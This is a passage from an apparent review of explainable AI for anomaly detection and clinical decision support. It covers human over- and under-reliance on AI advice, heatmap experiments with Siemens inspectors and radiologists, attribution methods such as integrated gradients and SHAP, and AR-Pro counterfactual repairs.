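In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 223 doctors, but made all the advice correct and added arrows pointing to the relevant area of the X-ray in half of each doctor's cases. Every disagreement with the advice was therefore under-reliance, and the study could not measure over-reliance.

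The radiologists were more likely than the other doctors to accept correct advice, with about 2.2 times the odds, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experts distrusted unexplained advice. Adding arrows raised the other doctors' agreement by a statistically significant 5.7 percentage points, and the radiologists' by 3.4 points, which was not significant. So only the less specialised doctors clearly rejected more good advice when it came without an explanation. The radiologists accepted nearly all the advice with or without arrows, so the arrows could not have raised their agreement much.

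This time the radiologists did not rate the supposed AI advice as worse. This may be because participants in the earlier experiment had seen the adviser make mistakes. For correct advice without arrows, the AI's average rating was 4.96 out of 7 in the experiment with errors and 5.28 in the one without. The supposed human adviser's ratings were almost identical, at 5.28 and 5.26. The researchers conclude that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. If so, experts may distrust a detector mainly because they have seen it fail, and an explanation would not necessarily restore their trust.

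Doctors can under-rely on a system without expressing any distrust. In the lung pathology trial, the AI's predictions were right in 97.7 per cent of readings, but the pathologists using them were right in only 91.7 per cent. The trial's figures, which combine experts and juniors, imply that the pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis about 350 times when the correct one was on the screen, nearly four times as often as they matched one of the AI's errors. Under-reliance was therefore the more common mistake, though some caution was reasonable because the pathologists could not have known in advance how good the AI was.

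Under-reliance can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Other evidence suggests that following a machine can harm skilled people's performance more than beginners'. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study of mammogram readers who used computer prompts. The prompts raised sensitivity by 0.016 among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 0.145 among the six who were best. A missing prompt can mislead an expert who would have found the cancer unaided, but it makes no difference to a beginner who would have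 missed it anyway.

### When experts are right to reject an alarm

Rejecting an output counts as under-reliance only if the output is right. Many published anomaly detectors are wrong often enough to deserve distrust, as PatchCore and INP-Former were on MVTec AD 2. An engineer who ignored most of these detectors' alarms might have learned how unreliable they are. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) tested 19 detectors on manufactured parts with reflective surfaces and subtle defects, then built an inspection tool that keeps a person in the loop.

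Experts may also have information that the detector lacks. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) tested many detectors for signs of clogging in data from a nuclear power station. Many raised the same false alarms, two of which coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns. An operator who knew the maintenance schedule could have dismissed those two alarms at once, while a newcomer might have started looking for a blockage.

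This example also shows why the four-cell table is difficult to apply to anomaly detectors. The detectors correctly flagged unusual readings, but they were wrong if the alarm was supposed to mean clogging. Doctors can later confirm or refute a classifier's diagnosis, whereas an alarm that only reports a departure from normal can be correct and still useless. Before measuring reliance, researchers would have to decide whether an alarm is right whenever the readings are unusual or only when there is a fault.

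### From doctors' classifiers to rare faults

Faults are much rarer in practice than in these experiments. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 parts are defective, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of the defects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound parts. It raises 585 alarms, 90 of them real and 495 false. An inspector who dismisses every alarm is right about 85 per cent of them but lets every defect through. Workers who see five or six false alarms for every real one could easily stop investigating, whether or not the alarms come with explanations. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) describe this risk for software that looks for underwater mines in sonar images. Designers accept many false alarms to avoid missing a mine, but these may make operators trust and use the system less.

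The same detector leaves 9,415 parts unflagged, and only 10 of these are defective. An inspector who stopped looking at unflagged parts would miss a defect about once in every 940 of them and would rarely find out. Nearly a quarter of the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used showed a cancer that the AI had missed. Their readers had far more chances to learn that an unflagged image could not be trusted, but their sensitivity still fell.

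Even without a detector, the chance that people miss a target rises steeply as targets become rare, and trained radiologists and baggage screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1 per cent of cases contain a target, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. A detector that flags nothing could make people more likely still to miss a target. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched mammograms for rare cancers with computer prompts, and they missed many of them when the prompt was wrong or absent.

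More accurate detectors may not prevent over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones if doing so took extra work. In a factory, dismantling a part that the detector has passed is extra work, so it is usually easier to accept the result.

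Experience may also protect less against over-reliance when faults are unfamiliar. Veteran radiologists can reject a wrong rating partly because they have seen many cancers, but veteran inspectors have no past cases to compare with a defect that nobody has seen before. They still know what undamaged parts look like, which may be enough to recognise a broken pin but not to judge an odd pattern in 51 sensor readings. On such readings, experts could depend on the detector about as much as beginners do. The experiments with doctors don't show whether this happens, because they used familiar diseases.

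## Does showing the location improve people's decisions?

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with factory workers inspecting circuit boards and one with radiologists reading chest X-rays. In each, two groups received the same AI output, but only one also saw heatmaps. The group with heatmaps was more accurate in both experiments. The factory experiment is strong evidence that location alone can improve decisions, even for circuit boards, which Ji and colleagues had given as an example of data where location may not be enough.

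### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The first experiment took place in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample had 13.8 years of experience on average and knew the products. Each worker looked at 200 images of circuit boards and approved or rejected each board. Of the boards, 172 were sound and 28 had missing, wrong or faulty components. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image.

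Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. They randomly assigned 26 of the 48 workers to see a heatmap as well.

The AI was a real anomaly detector trained on 200 images of defect-free boards. It scored each new image by its structural similarity to those images, and the heatmap marked the regions that differed most from a defect-free board. With a threshold of 90, the detector caught 26 of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged three defect-free ones.

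Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of defective boards a worker rejected and the percentage of sound boards the worker approved. A worker who approved every board would be right on 86 per cent of them but have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

Across 9,600 assessments, balanced accuracy was 96.3 per cent with heatmaps and 88.6 per cent without. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points. Workers with heatmaps caught about 26 of the 28 defective boards on average, while workers without them caught 23. Those with heatmaps took no longer, at about five seconds per board. Nineteen of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better than the detector alone.

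The main analysis excluded the six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had no heatmap. This could have biased the comparison, but the difference was still 8.1 points when Senoner and colleagues included everyone they had excluded.

### Chest X-rays

The second experiment, in 2024, involved 113 American radiologists with an average of 13.5 years in the job. Each examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. All the radiologists saw an AI score on the same scale, and 52 of them also saw a heatmap.

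This AI was a classifier trained on 224,316 labelled X-rays, so it had no anomaly map of its own. The heatmaps came from GradCAM, the attribution method that did poorly in the Utrecht ECG study. The classifier found five of the seven X-rays with lesions and wrongly flagged three of the 43 without.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
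|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Radiologists' balanced accuracy was 4.7 points higher with heatmaps (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77 per cent of these with heatmaps and 68 per cent without. The heatmaps did not help them find more lesions.

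### Better judgement or more agreement?

Heatmaps can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often, if the AI is more accurate than they are. Both AIs were more accurate than the people who saw only the AI's scores. The detector's balanced accuracy was 95.6 per cent, against 88.6 for those workers, and the X-ray classifier's was 82.2 per cent, against 79.1 for those radiologists. A study can show that heatmaps improve judgement only if it also finds that people overrule more of the AI's mistakes.

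The workers usually overruled the detector when it was wrong. It was wrong on only five boards, so the percentages in the table correspond to 126 of 130 wrong predictions overruled with heatmaps and 95 of 110 without, a statistically significant difference. Two of the five were defective boards that the detector had passed. Workers with heatmaps accepted only four wrong predictions in total, so they must have rejected those two boards at least 92 per cent of the time. By contrast, the readers in the British mammography study missed many more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

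Still, most of the workers' gain came from following correct predictions more often. Workers without heatmaps averaged about 13 mistakes on the 200 boards, and all but one of these came from overruling the detector when it was right. Workers with heatmaps averaged about three mistakes. The heatmaps therefore mainly reduced under-reliance. They also helped workers catch the detector's errors, but this improvement, though large in percentage terms, prevented only about half a mistake per worker.

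Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and more of its wrong ones. They overruled 132 of 260 wrong predictions, while radiologists without heatmaps overruled 176 of 305. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and their preregistered hypotheses about reliance covered only correct predictions. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a confidence interval from a fall of about 15 percentage points in the share of wrong predictions overruled to a rise of about one point. The same five X-rays and the same radiologists recur throughout the data, so the true uncertainty could be larger or smaller.

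The experiment gives no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. The results are what we would expect if the heatmaps had simply made the AI more persuasive, but they don't establish that heatmaps made radiologists over-rely on it. Most of the AI errors that radiologists accepted were false alarms. Radiologists in both groups found about 90 per cent of the lesions, so they often caught ones the AI had missed.

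### Why the heatmaps helped workers more

The reference image is probably an important part of the explanation. It let workers compare each bright spot with a faultless board and dismiss any that were only dust. Senoner and colleagues point out in their supplement that faultless boards of one type always look identical, whereas the chests of healthy patients can look very different. A radiologist therefore has no such reference image and must judge from experience whether a bright spot marks a lesion or a normal structure.

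A third experiment supports this account. Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit-board task to people recruited online, who had the reference image but no special knowledge of the product. Balanced accuracy was 72.4 per cent without AI, 81.4 per cent with the score and 87.6 per cent with the score and heatmap. Heatmaps also raised the share of wrong AI predictions that participants overruled, from 65.8 to 79.1 per cent. These participants should have gained little if heatmaps worked only by drawing on expert knowledge.

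This is also the closest available test of the circuit-board example in *AR-Pro*, which concerned inexperienced workers. Seeing the location clearly helped beginners, but it did not make up for their inexperience. Even with heatmaps, they missed 22 per cent of the defects and would have done better to copy the detector. Siemens workers with heatmaps missed 7 per cent. Some of the beginners may have tried less hard than the Siemens workers, who were doing their own job, so lack of knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

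The two main experiments differed in more than the reference image. The factory's AI was more accurate, so workers may have had better reason to rely on it. Its heatmap compared the board with defect-free ones, whereas GradCAM estimated which regions had influenced a classifier. The consequences of error differed too. Missing a lesion can be fatal, and Senoner and colleagues think this made the radiologists cautious, which would explain why they kept so many false alarms. An experiment that varied only the reference image, for instance by hiding it from half of the workers, could show how much it matters.

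### No group received a reason

Senoner and colleagues compared a score with a score plus a location. No group learned what kind of defect the detector had found, what the board should have looked like at that spot, or which rule the defect broke. The results therefore cannot show whether giving a reason would have improved decisions further, or whether it would have worked better than the heatmap.

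The task also required little explanation. Workers only had to approve or reject each board, and Siemens treated all defects as equally bad. Someone who noticed that a marked component differed from the reference could reject the board without knowing what the component was. A technician who had to repair the board, or an engineer looking for the faulty machine, would need to know more. The experiment shows that people can make better decisions without being able to say why something is anomalous, so it does not refute Ji and colleagues' premise that users may find this hard to explain.

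It is also unclear whether the heatmap worked as an explanation. It gave workers new information, since a score of 60 does not show where to look. Senoner and colleagues argue that it added no information from the AI, because both groups had the same score. Workers had about five seconds per board, so a mark in the right spot would have saved them search time, no matter where it came from. To separate this benefit from any effect of explaining the AI's score, researchers could add a group that sees the same marks but believes that a colleague drew them.

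*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tests AI-written captions for several kinds of explanatory graphics, including an anomaly heatmap of a circuit board with the same 0-to-100 score and threshold of 90. The caption explains that the heatmap shows where the model found an anomaly, "not why it occurred or which defect type it is". The study measures how well people think they understand the graphic and how much they trust it, but not whether this warning changes their decisions.

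In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists named the heatmap as one of the most essential features of an AI system for chest X-rays, because it helped them find and assess what the AI had flagged. Several also wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion. One suggestion was that it should distinguish types of lesion, such as a calcified nodule from a soft-tissue mass. These are preferences, and the extra text might not improve radiologists' decisions. This could be tested with a randomised experiment like the one in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases and different groups received different formats of written explanation.

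### Mixed results in medicine

Other medical studies give a less favourable picture. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 participants making decisions. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI:

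- Five found that performance improved.
- Six found no effect.
- Two found that performance got worse.

In three studies, explanations made wrong AI advice more harmful because clinicians accepted it more often. In two, explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice. These findings match the radiologists' results, in which agreement with the AI rose whether it was right or wrong. The effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right, so the same heatmap could improve decisions in a hospital with an accurate system and worsen them in one with a poor system.

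Jackson and colleagues included anything that its designers intended to explain, support or clarify the AI's decisions, so their count of 13 covers much more than showing location and can't establish whether heatmaps help. The count also gives small and large studies equal weight, and a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. A larger review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, likewise found both positive and negative effects from explanations and from displays of the AI's uncertainty.

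The size of the gain varies even among studies that isolate the effect of the explanation. Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that the gain was smaller because participants also saw deliberately biased AI, which may have made them suspicious of the explanations. Real users also see faulty explanations, so the smaller gain may be more realistic for some systems.

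Newer studies have not settled the matter, and none of the following repeats the factory experiment:

- **Eye disease:** *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* comes closest in design. Six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina, first alone, then with the AI's answer and its confidence, and then with up to 12 boxes marking the most important regions. Three of the six were authors of the paper, and so small a group could not give a precise estimate of what the boxes added.
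- **Lung cancer:** In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent and they read about a quarter faster. But they were seeing the same images for the second time, so practice and memory could account for some or all of the improvement.
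- **Radiology reports:** *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations reduced lay people's mistakes both when the AI's recommendation was right and when it was wrong. This resembles the result with the workers, but the participants were reading text, so it does not test whether a location in an image helps.

### What power-plant operators found helpful

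Many anomaly detectors monitor sensors, but there is less evidence about the people who use these detectors. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for a coal-fired plant in Boxberg, Germany. An autoencoder detected anomalies in the plant's sensor readings, and the dashboard offered several kinds of explanation. In September 2023 the researchers interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate each part of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

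The operators gave the highest rating to a chart of how much each sensor had contributed to the anomaly score. For sensor data this is a form of localisation, and it showed the control room where in the plant to send someone. The operators also gave a high rating to a graph that plotted a sensor's actual readings against the autoencoder's expected values. Their existing screens did not show this comparison, and looking up the normal limits took many steps. Unlike the contribution chart, the graph shows the direction and size of the deviation.

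The chart showed an anomaly's location using standard industry codes for the sensors, which experienced control-room operators could read but new field operators often could not. After the interviews, the researchers added a component that translates the codes and another that summarises the anomaly in a short paragraph.

Dix and colleagues asked operators what they wanted but did not test whether it helped them identify real faults or dismiss false alarms, which five short interviews could not have measured. Ratings can also be a poor guide to whether people received an explanation at all. After the Siemens experiment, workers rated on a seven-point scale whether the AI gave clear explanations for its outputs. The average rating was 5.04 among those who had heatmaps and 4.59 among those who had seen only a number. The groups differed much more clearly in their decisions than in these ratings.

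### Three kinds of evidence

In their reply to the Utrecht ECG study, Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that researchers should assess explainable AI in healthcare using three kinds of evidence. Distinguishing these kinds is also useful for factory detectors.

| Evidence | Question | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | Is the AI's output right? | Compare outputs with known answers |
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation reflect what the model computed? | Alter the marked region and recompute the score |
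| Effect on decisions | Do people decide better with the explanation? | Give people the same output with and without it |

Detector accuracy, heatmap faithfulness and better decisions do not guarantee one another. The Utrecht classifiers were highly accurate, but their heatmaps did poorly on tests of faithfulness. An unfaithful heatmap can also improve a decision. Suppose a detector flags a circuit board because of glare, while a separate attribution method happens to mark a missing capacitor. The worker rightly rejects the board, although the heatmap misrepresents the reason for the alarm. A faithful heatmap would have marked the glare, which might have prompted an engineer to move the lamp but would not have helped the worker find the missing part.

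Senoner and colleagues provide the first and third kinds of evidence. They did not test whether altering the marked regions changed the AI's scores. For the eight X-rays that the classifier had flagged, they compared GradCAM's heatmaps with those of two other attribution methods and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. The choice of method therefore made only a moderate difference, but methods that agree can all be unfaithful. The experiments support using heatmaps to help people inspect boards, but provide little evidence about whether the heatmaps reveal how the AI works.

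Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend that randomised studies of ECG readers measure clinicians' diagnoses and also how often they override the AI's errors and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. This matters because, in the chest X-ray results, radiologists' balanced accuracy was higher with heatmaps, and only the override rates raise the possibility that the heatmaps also made the AI's mistakes more convincing.

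### How cardiology papers check their explanations

Most research on explainable AI for the heart stops well short of this standard. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, found 213 papers published up to August 2023 that applied explanation methods to cardiac data. They sorted the papers by how the researchers had checked the explanations, and a few papers fell into more than one group:

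- 92 papers, or 43 per cent, did not check them at all.
- 79 compared them with earlier publications.
- 27 used a quantitative test, such as removing the features marked as important and measuring the loss of accuracy.
- 23 asked doctors or other experts to judge them.

Comparing an explanation with the literature is a weak test. Salih and colleagues warn that researchers can pick the publications that agree with their results, and only one study's explanation contradicted earlier findings. Its heatmap for long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder, marked the QRS complex, which nobody had reported as important for the condition. The network might have discovered something new, or the heatmap might have been wrong. Comparing the heatmap with the literature could not show which, because the literature records what doctors already know about the disease, not what the network computed.

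Most of the 23 papers with expert reviews did not report how many experts took part or how experienced they were, and four relied on a single expert. The experts mostly judged plausibility, meaning whether an explanation matched what they expected. The review has no separate category for studies of whether doctors made better decisions.

Later work has a similar emphasis. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging* reviews 28 studies, most of which highlighted influential image regions, and concludes that such methods can give clinically plausible explanations. In *ECG-XPLAIM*, Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise abnormal heart rhythms and tested its accuracy thoroughly, including on a second public dataset, where its AUROC for atrial fibrillation was 0.988. They added GradCAM heatmaps and assessed interpretability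 by examining which parts of the ECG the heatmaps marked in correctly and wrongly classified recordings. They found the marked segments physiologically relevant, but their methods include no comparison of doctors reading ECGs with and without the heatmaps.

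## Can a detector show what a normal version would have looked like?

The power-plant operators in Boxberg liked a graph that plotted a sensor's readings against the autoencoder's expected values. Ji and colleagues extend this idea to the whole input. Their system, AR-Pro, alters a flagged photograph or recording to make it look normal, so users can compare the two. The altered version is called a counterfactual repair if the detector classifies it as normal. Other methods for sensor data also compare a flagged reading with normal ones, but they report only how much each sensor contributed to the difference.

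### Comparing a flagged reading with a normal one

Some detectors give one score for many sensors and no local scores. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, work out which sensors account for such a score. One of their examples is a small aircraft whose fuel pump partially failed in flight. Fuel pressure was normally between 50 and 80 psi, but during the failure it rose to between 80 and 120 psi.

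Their detector, F, gives normal readings a score near 1 and anomalous readings a score near 0. They collect past readings that scored close to 1, sort them into clusters so that every normal operating state is represented, and choose the one nearest to the flagged reading as the baseline. They then move in a straight line from the flagged reading x to the baseline x′ and add up how much each sensor contributes to the rise in the score:

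IGᵢ = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + a(x′ − x)) da

Here ∂F/∂xᵢ is how fast the score changes with sensor i, and a runs from 0 at the flagged reading to 1 at the baseline. Researchers call this method integrated gradients. The sensors' contributions add up to F(x′) − F(x), the whole difference between the two scores.

The choice of baseline can change which sensor appears abnormal. Suppose a machine has two normal states: off, with pump speed and water flow both at 0, and on, with both at 10. A reading with a pump speed of 10 and a flow of 0 is equally far from both states. The flow is too low if the baseline is the "on" state, but the pump is too fast if the baseline is the "off" state. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) describes this dependence on a baseline as a major limit on the practical use of integrated gradients for anomalies.

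Sipple and Youssef tested their method on 448 anomalous readings from the aircraft and 406 from an office ventilation unit, for which technicians had picked out the relevant sensors. The method's average attribution error was 6.0 per cent for the aircraft and 7.5 per cent for the ventilation unit, compared with 7.4 and 13.1 per cent for SHAP and 12.8 and 13.8 per cent for LIME. In the ventilation unit, a faulty temperature sensor had led to too much airflow, a hot-water valve that was about 100 per cent open and a low room temperature. Even with a perfect attribution, the technician would still have to trace these symptoms back to the one broken sensor, a diagnosis that Sipple and Youssef deliberately leave out of their method.

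### Why did the network expect a 4?

In the example with three sensors, the network reconstructed a reading of 9 as 4, and users could not tell why. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that partly explains such values. For each of the features with the largest reconstruction errors, it uses SHAP to estimate how the other features influenced the reconstructed value.

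Their example is a large prescription of painkillers for a 30-year-old man. The amount is 1 on a rescaled range, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient's age, his lack of other illnesses and a previous prescription five days earlier all pushed the expected amount down. A recent car accident pushed it up, towards the real value. An investigator can see from this that the amount is unusual for a healthy young man, but that the accident might justify it. A list of the features with large errors would have contained only the drug amount, the purchase delay and the doctor's name.

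Antwarg and colleagues also gave a car manufacturer's experts explanations for 114 suspicious warranty claims, each described by 1,000 features. In over 85 per cent of the claims, the first one to three features listed explained why the claim was anomalous. Four experts said in interviews that the explanations showed them where to start, especially with complicated claims. There was no comparison group, so these opinions can't establish whether the explanations improved the experts' decisions.

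SHAP also depends on other data, because it measures a feature's influence by replacing the feature's value. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines a version that takes the replacement from a baseline. Antwarg and colleagues use a set of background examples instead. When they tested 5,000 artificial anomalies with known causes, seven explanations left out a feature until the researchers enlarged the background set.

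Attribution often fails to identify the attacked component in more realistic data. SWaT is a water-treatment testbed whose recordings include cyberattacks on known components. In an attack on one pump, ordinary SHAP assigned the pump 11.6 per cent of the attribution, while *ShaTS* (2025), a version adapted to time series, assigned it 82.1 per cent. But in an attack on a valve, neither version listed the valve among its top components. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives separate results for 24 SWaT attacks, and in ten of them the method's top three included none of the attacked components.

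Even when attribution finds the right pump, an engineer can't tell from "82.1 per cent" what the pump should have been doing. The baseline reading would help, but it comes from another moment, so it also differs from the flagged reading in harmless ways. A repair is meant to remove those differences. For a circuit board, it would show the same board in the same position and lighting, without the lump of metal.

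### Four properties of a good repair

Ji and colleagues use the detector's own local scores to define what a repair should achieve. They first create a fixed mask covering the parts of the original input with high local scores. Below, s is the total anomaly score, s_in is the score of the parts inside the mask, and s_out is the score of the parts outside it.

1. **Overall improvement:** s(repair) < s(original)
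2. **Similarity:** repair ≈ original, outside the mask
3. **Localised improvement:** s_in(repair) < s_in(original)
4. **Non-degradation:** s_out(repair) ≤ s_out(original) + δ

The tolerance δ is the largest acceptable increase in the score outside the mask. The second property rules out repairs that have a low score but look like a different object. The third and fourth rule out repairs that lower the total score by improving the wrong part or damaging a sound one.

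Suppose the readings are (5, 2, 9) and the third sensor is inside the mask. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fix the expected values at (5, 2, 4) and set δ to 1. A real autoencoder would compute a new reconstruction for each repair, so its expected values could change.

| | Original (5, 2, 9) | Repair (5, 2, 4.5) | Repair (7, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local scores | 0, 0, 25 | 0, 0, 0.25 | 4, 0, 0 |
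| Total score | 25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Score inside the mask | 25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Score outside the mask | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Largest change outside the mask | n/a | 0 | 2 |

The repair (5, 2, 4.5) has all four properties. The repair (7, 2, 4) lowers the total score and corrects the third sensor's reading perfectly, but it needlessly changes the first sensor's reading from 5 to 7. The score outside the mask rises to 4, above the limit of 1, so this repair lacks the fourth property. It also lacks the second unless a difference of 2 counts as similar. An engineer who trusted this repair would look for a fault in the first sensor, which was working normally.

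The four properties require a repair to be less anomalous than the original, but not to be normal. For example, (5, 2, 8) also has all four, since its total score drops from 25 to 16, but a detector with a threshold of 10 would still flag it. Ji and colleagues therefore check separately whether the detector accepts their repairs.

### Guided diffusion and masked in-filling

Ji and colleagues produce repairs with a diffusion model, a network that generates images or recordings by removing noise in many small steps. They train it only on normal examples, so it tends to generate normal-looking content. A repair proceeds as follows:

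1. The detector scores the flagged input, and a threshold on the local scores gives the mask.
2. The system starts from pure random noise of the same size as the input.
3. The diffusion model removes a little of the noise.
4. The system adjusts the result slightly to bring it closer to the four properties. This is the guidance.
5. The system adds noise to a copy of the original input, to match the current step. It uses this copy outside the mask and keeps the generated content only inside it. This is the masked in-filling.
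6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until no noise is left.

The guidance uses a loss, a number that grows as the repair departs from the properties:

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ + λ₄L₄

L₁ is the repair's total anomaly score, and L₂ is its distance from the original outside the mask. L₃ is positive only if the score inside the mask has risen, and L₄ only if the score outside has risen by more than δ. The weights λ set each term's importance. At every step, the system calculates which small change would reduce L fastest and moves the repair in that direction.

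For the readings (5, 2, 9), in-filling would keep the first two sensors close to 5 and 2 while the model generated a new third value, and the guidance would push that value towards a low anomaly score. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that neither step guarantees a repair with all four properties.

### Results on products and industrial sensors

Ji and colleagues tested AR-Pro on the products in VisA and MVTec AD and on three sets of industrial sensor data: SWaT, WADI (from a water-distribution testbed) and HAI (from an industrial control system). They compared it with a diffusion model without guidance. They judged whether a repair was normal using a threshold on the detector's score, set from the training data with 95 per cent confidence.

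| Dataset | Unguided repairs classed as normal | AR-Pro repairs classed as normal |
|---|---|---|
| VisA (median of 12 products) | 95% | 100% |
| MVTec AD (median of 15 products) | 100% | 100% |
| SWaT | 8% | 86% |
| WADI | 0% | 100% |
| HAI | 0% | 100% |

The AR-Pro paper reports that the detectors classed 99.26 per cent of its repairs as normal. This figure matches an unweighted average over the 27 photographed products and three sensor datasets, so it mostly reflects the photographs. The guidance made the largest difference on the sensor data. On MVTec AD, 13 of the 15 products already had a perfect score without guidance.

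AR-Pro's repairs of photographs were also far more similar to the originals outside the mask than the unguided model's, with a median improvement of about 97 per cent on both image datasets. The unguided model turned one circuit board around and left out the label "FC-75" on another, while AR-Pro kept the orientation and the label. These changes suggest that the unguided model, unlike AR-Pro, did not copy the area outside the mask from the original. If so, much of the gain in similarity comes from the copying, not from the guidance.

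AR-Pro's repairs were less similar to the original on some time series. With a detector based on the language model GPT-2, they were further from the original outside the mask than unguided repairs were on all three sensor datasets. On WADI, the average distance rose from 34.5 to 42.2. With a detector based on Llama 2, another language model, the distance fell almost to zero on WADI and HAI but rose from 3.1 to 7.3 on SWaT. Ji and colleagues think that keeping the signals smooth required wider changes. An engineer comparing such a repair with the original would see differences in readings that the detector had not marked.

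The repairs are slow, with a median time of 236 seconds for an image and 12 seconds for a time series on a server with three graphics processors. The Siemens workers spent about five seconds on each circuit board, so a four-minute repair would suit later investigation better than inspection on the line.

### A repair is only as good as the mask and the detector

If the mask misses a defect, in-filling copies it into the repair. The user then sees the same defect in both pictures and may conclude that it is normal. If the mask covers an undamaged component, the model may replace it with a slightly different one, and the user may mistake that difference for the fault. Such errors are likely because Ji and colleagues set each threshold so that 90 per cent of normal training scores fall below it, which means the mask covers about a tenth of an average normal training image.

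The detector that guides the repair is also used to judge whether it succeeded. A low score could mean either that the defect is gone or that the repair lowered the score without removing it. Training the diffusion model on normal examples makes the second outcome less likely, but only an independent check could rule it out. For example, researchers could score the repairs with another detector or ask inspectors to judge them.

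For VisA, the detector's acceptance of all of AR-Pro's repairs is especially weak evidence that they look normal. The detector's average image AUROC was 0.547, close to guessing. On one kind of macaroni it was only 0.261, so defective images usually got lower anomaly scores than normal ones. If the threshold accepts 95 per cent of normal test images, each defective image above it scores higher than at least 95 per cent of the normal ones, so at most 0.261/0.95, or about 27 per cent, of the defective images can be above it. The detector would then accept at least about 73 per cent of the defective images without any repair.

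The SWaT result means more because the GPT-2 detector there had an F1 of 0.914. If it accepted a repair, engineers could reasonably take that as a sign that the readings had become more normal.

Repairs also depend on locating the anomaly, more than the argument for them suggests. Ji and colleagues observe that anomalies usually occupy small regions, so their method, AR-Pro, changes only what the mask covers. A box with three tangerines has no correct mask, and a blank map leaves AR-Pro nothing to repair. The method therefore works best on local defects, which location already explains fairly well.

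AR-Pro's experiments also included no users and no medical data, although Ji and colleagues used EEGs and heart sounds as examples. Unlike an anomaly map, a repair would give a new worker a defect-free board for comparison, but it would not tell them which rule the defect breaks.

### More than one way to be normal

The earlier example of an all-black image among handwritten digits had ten possible repairs, one for each digit. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2026) generates several counterfactuals for each anomaly without a mask. In one example, the normal images are pink digits and the digit one in any colour. A green seven is anomalous, and turning it pink or into a one would make it normal.

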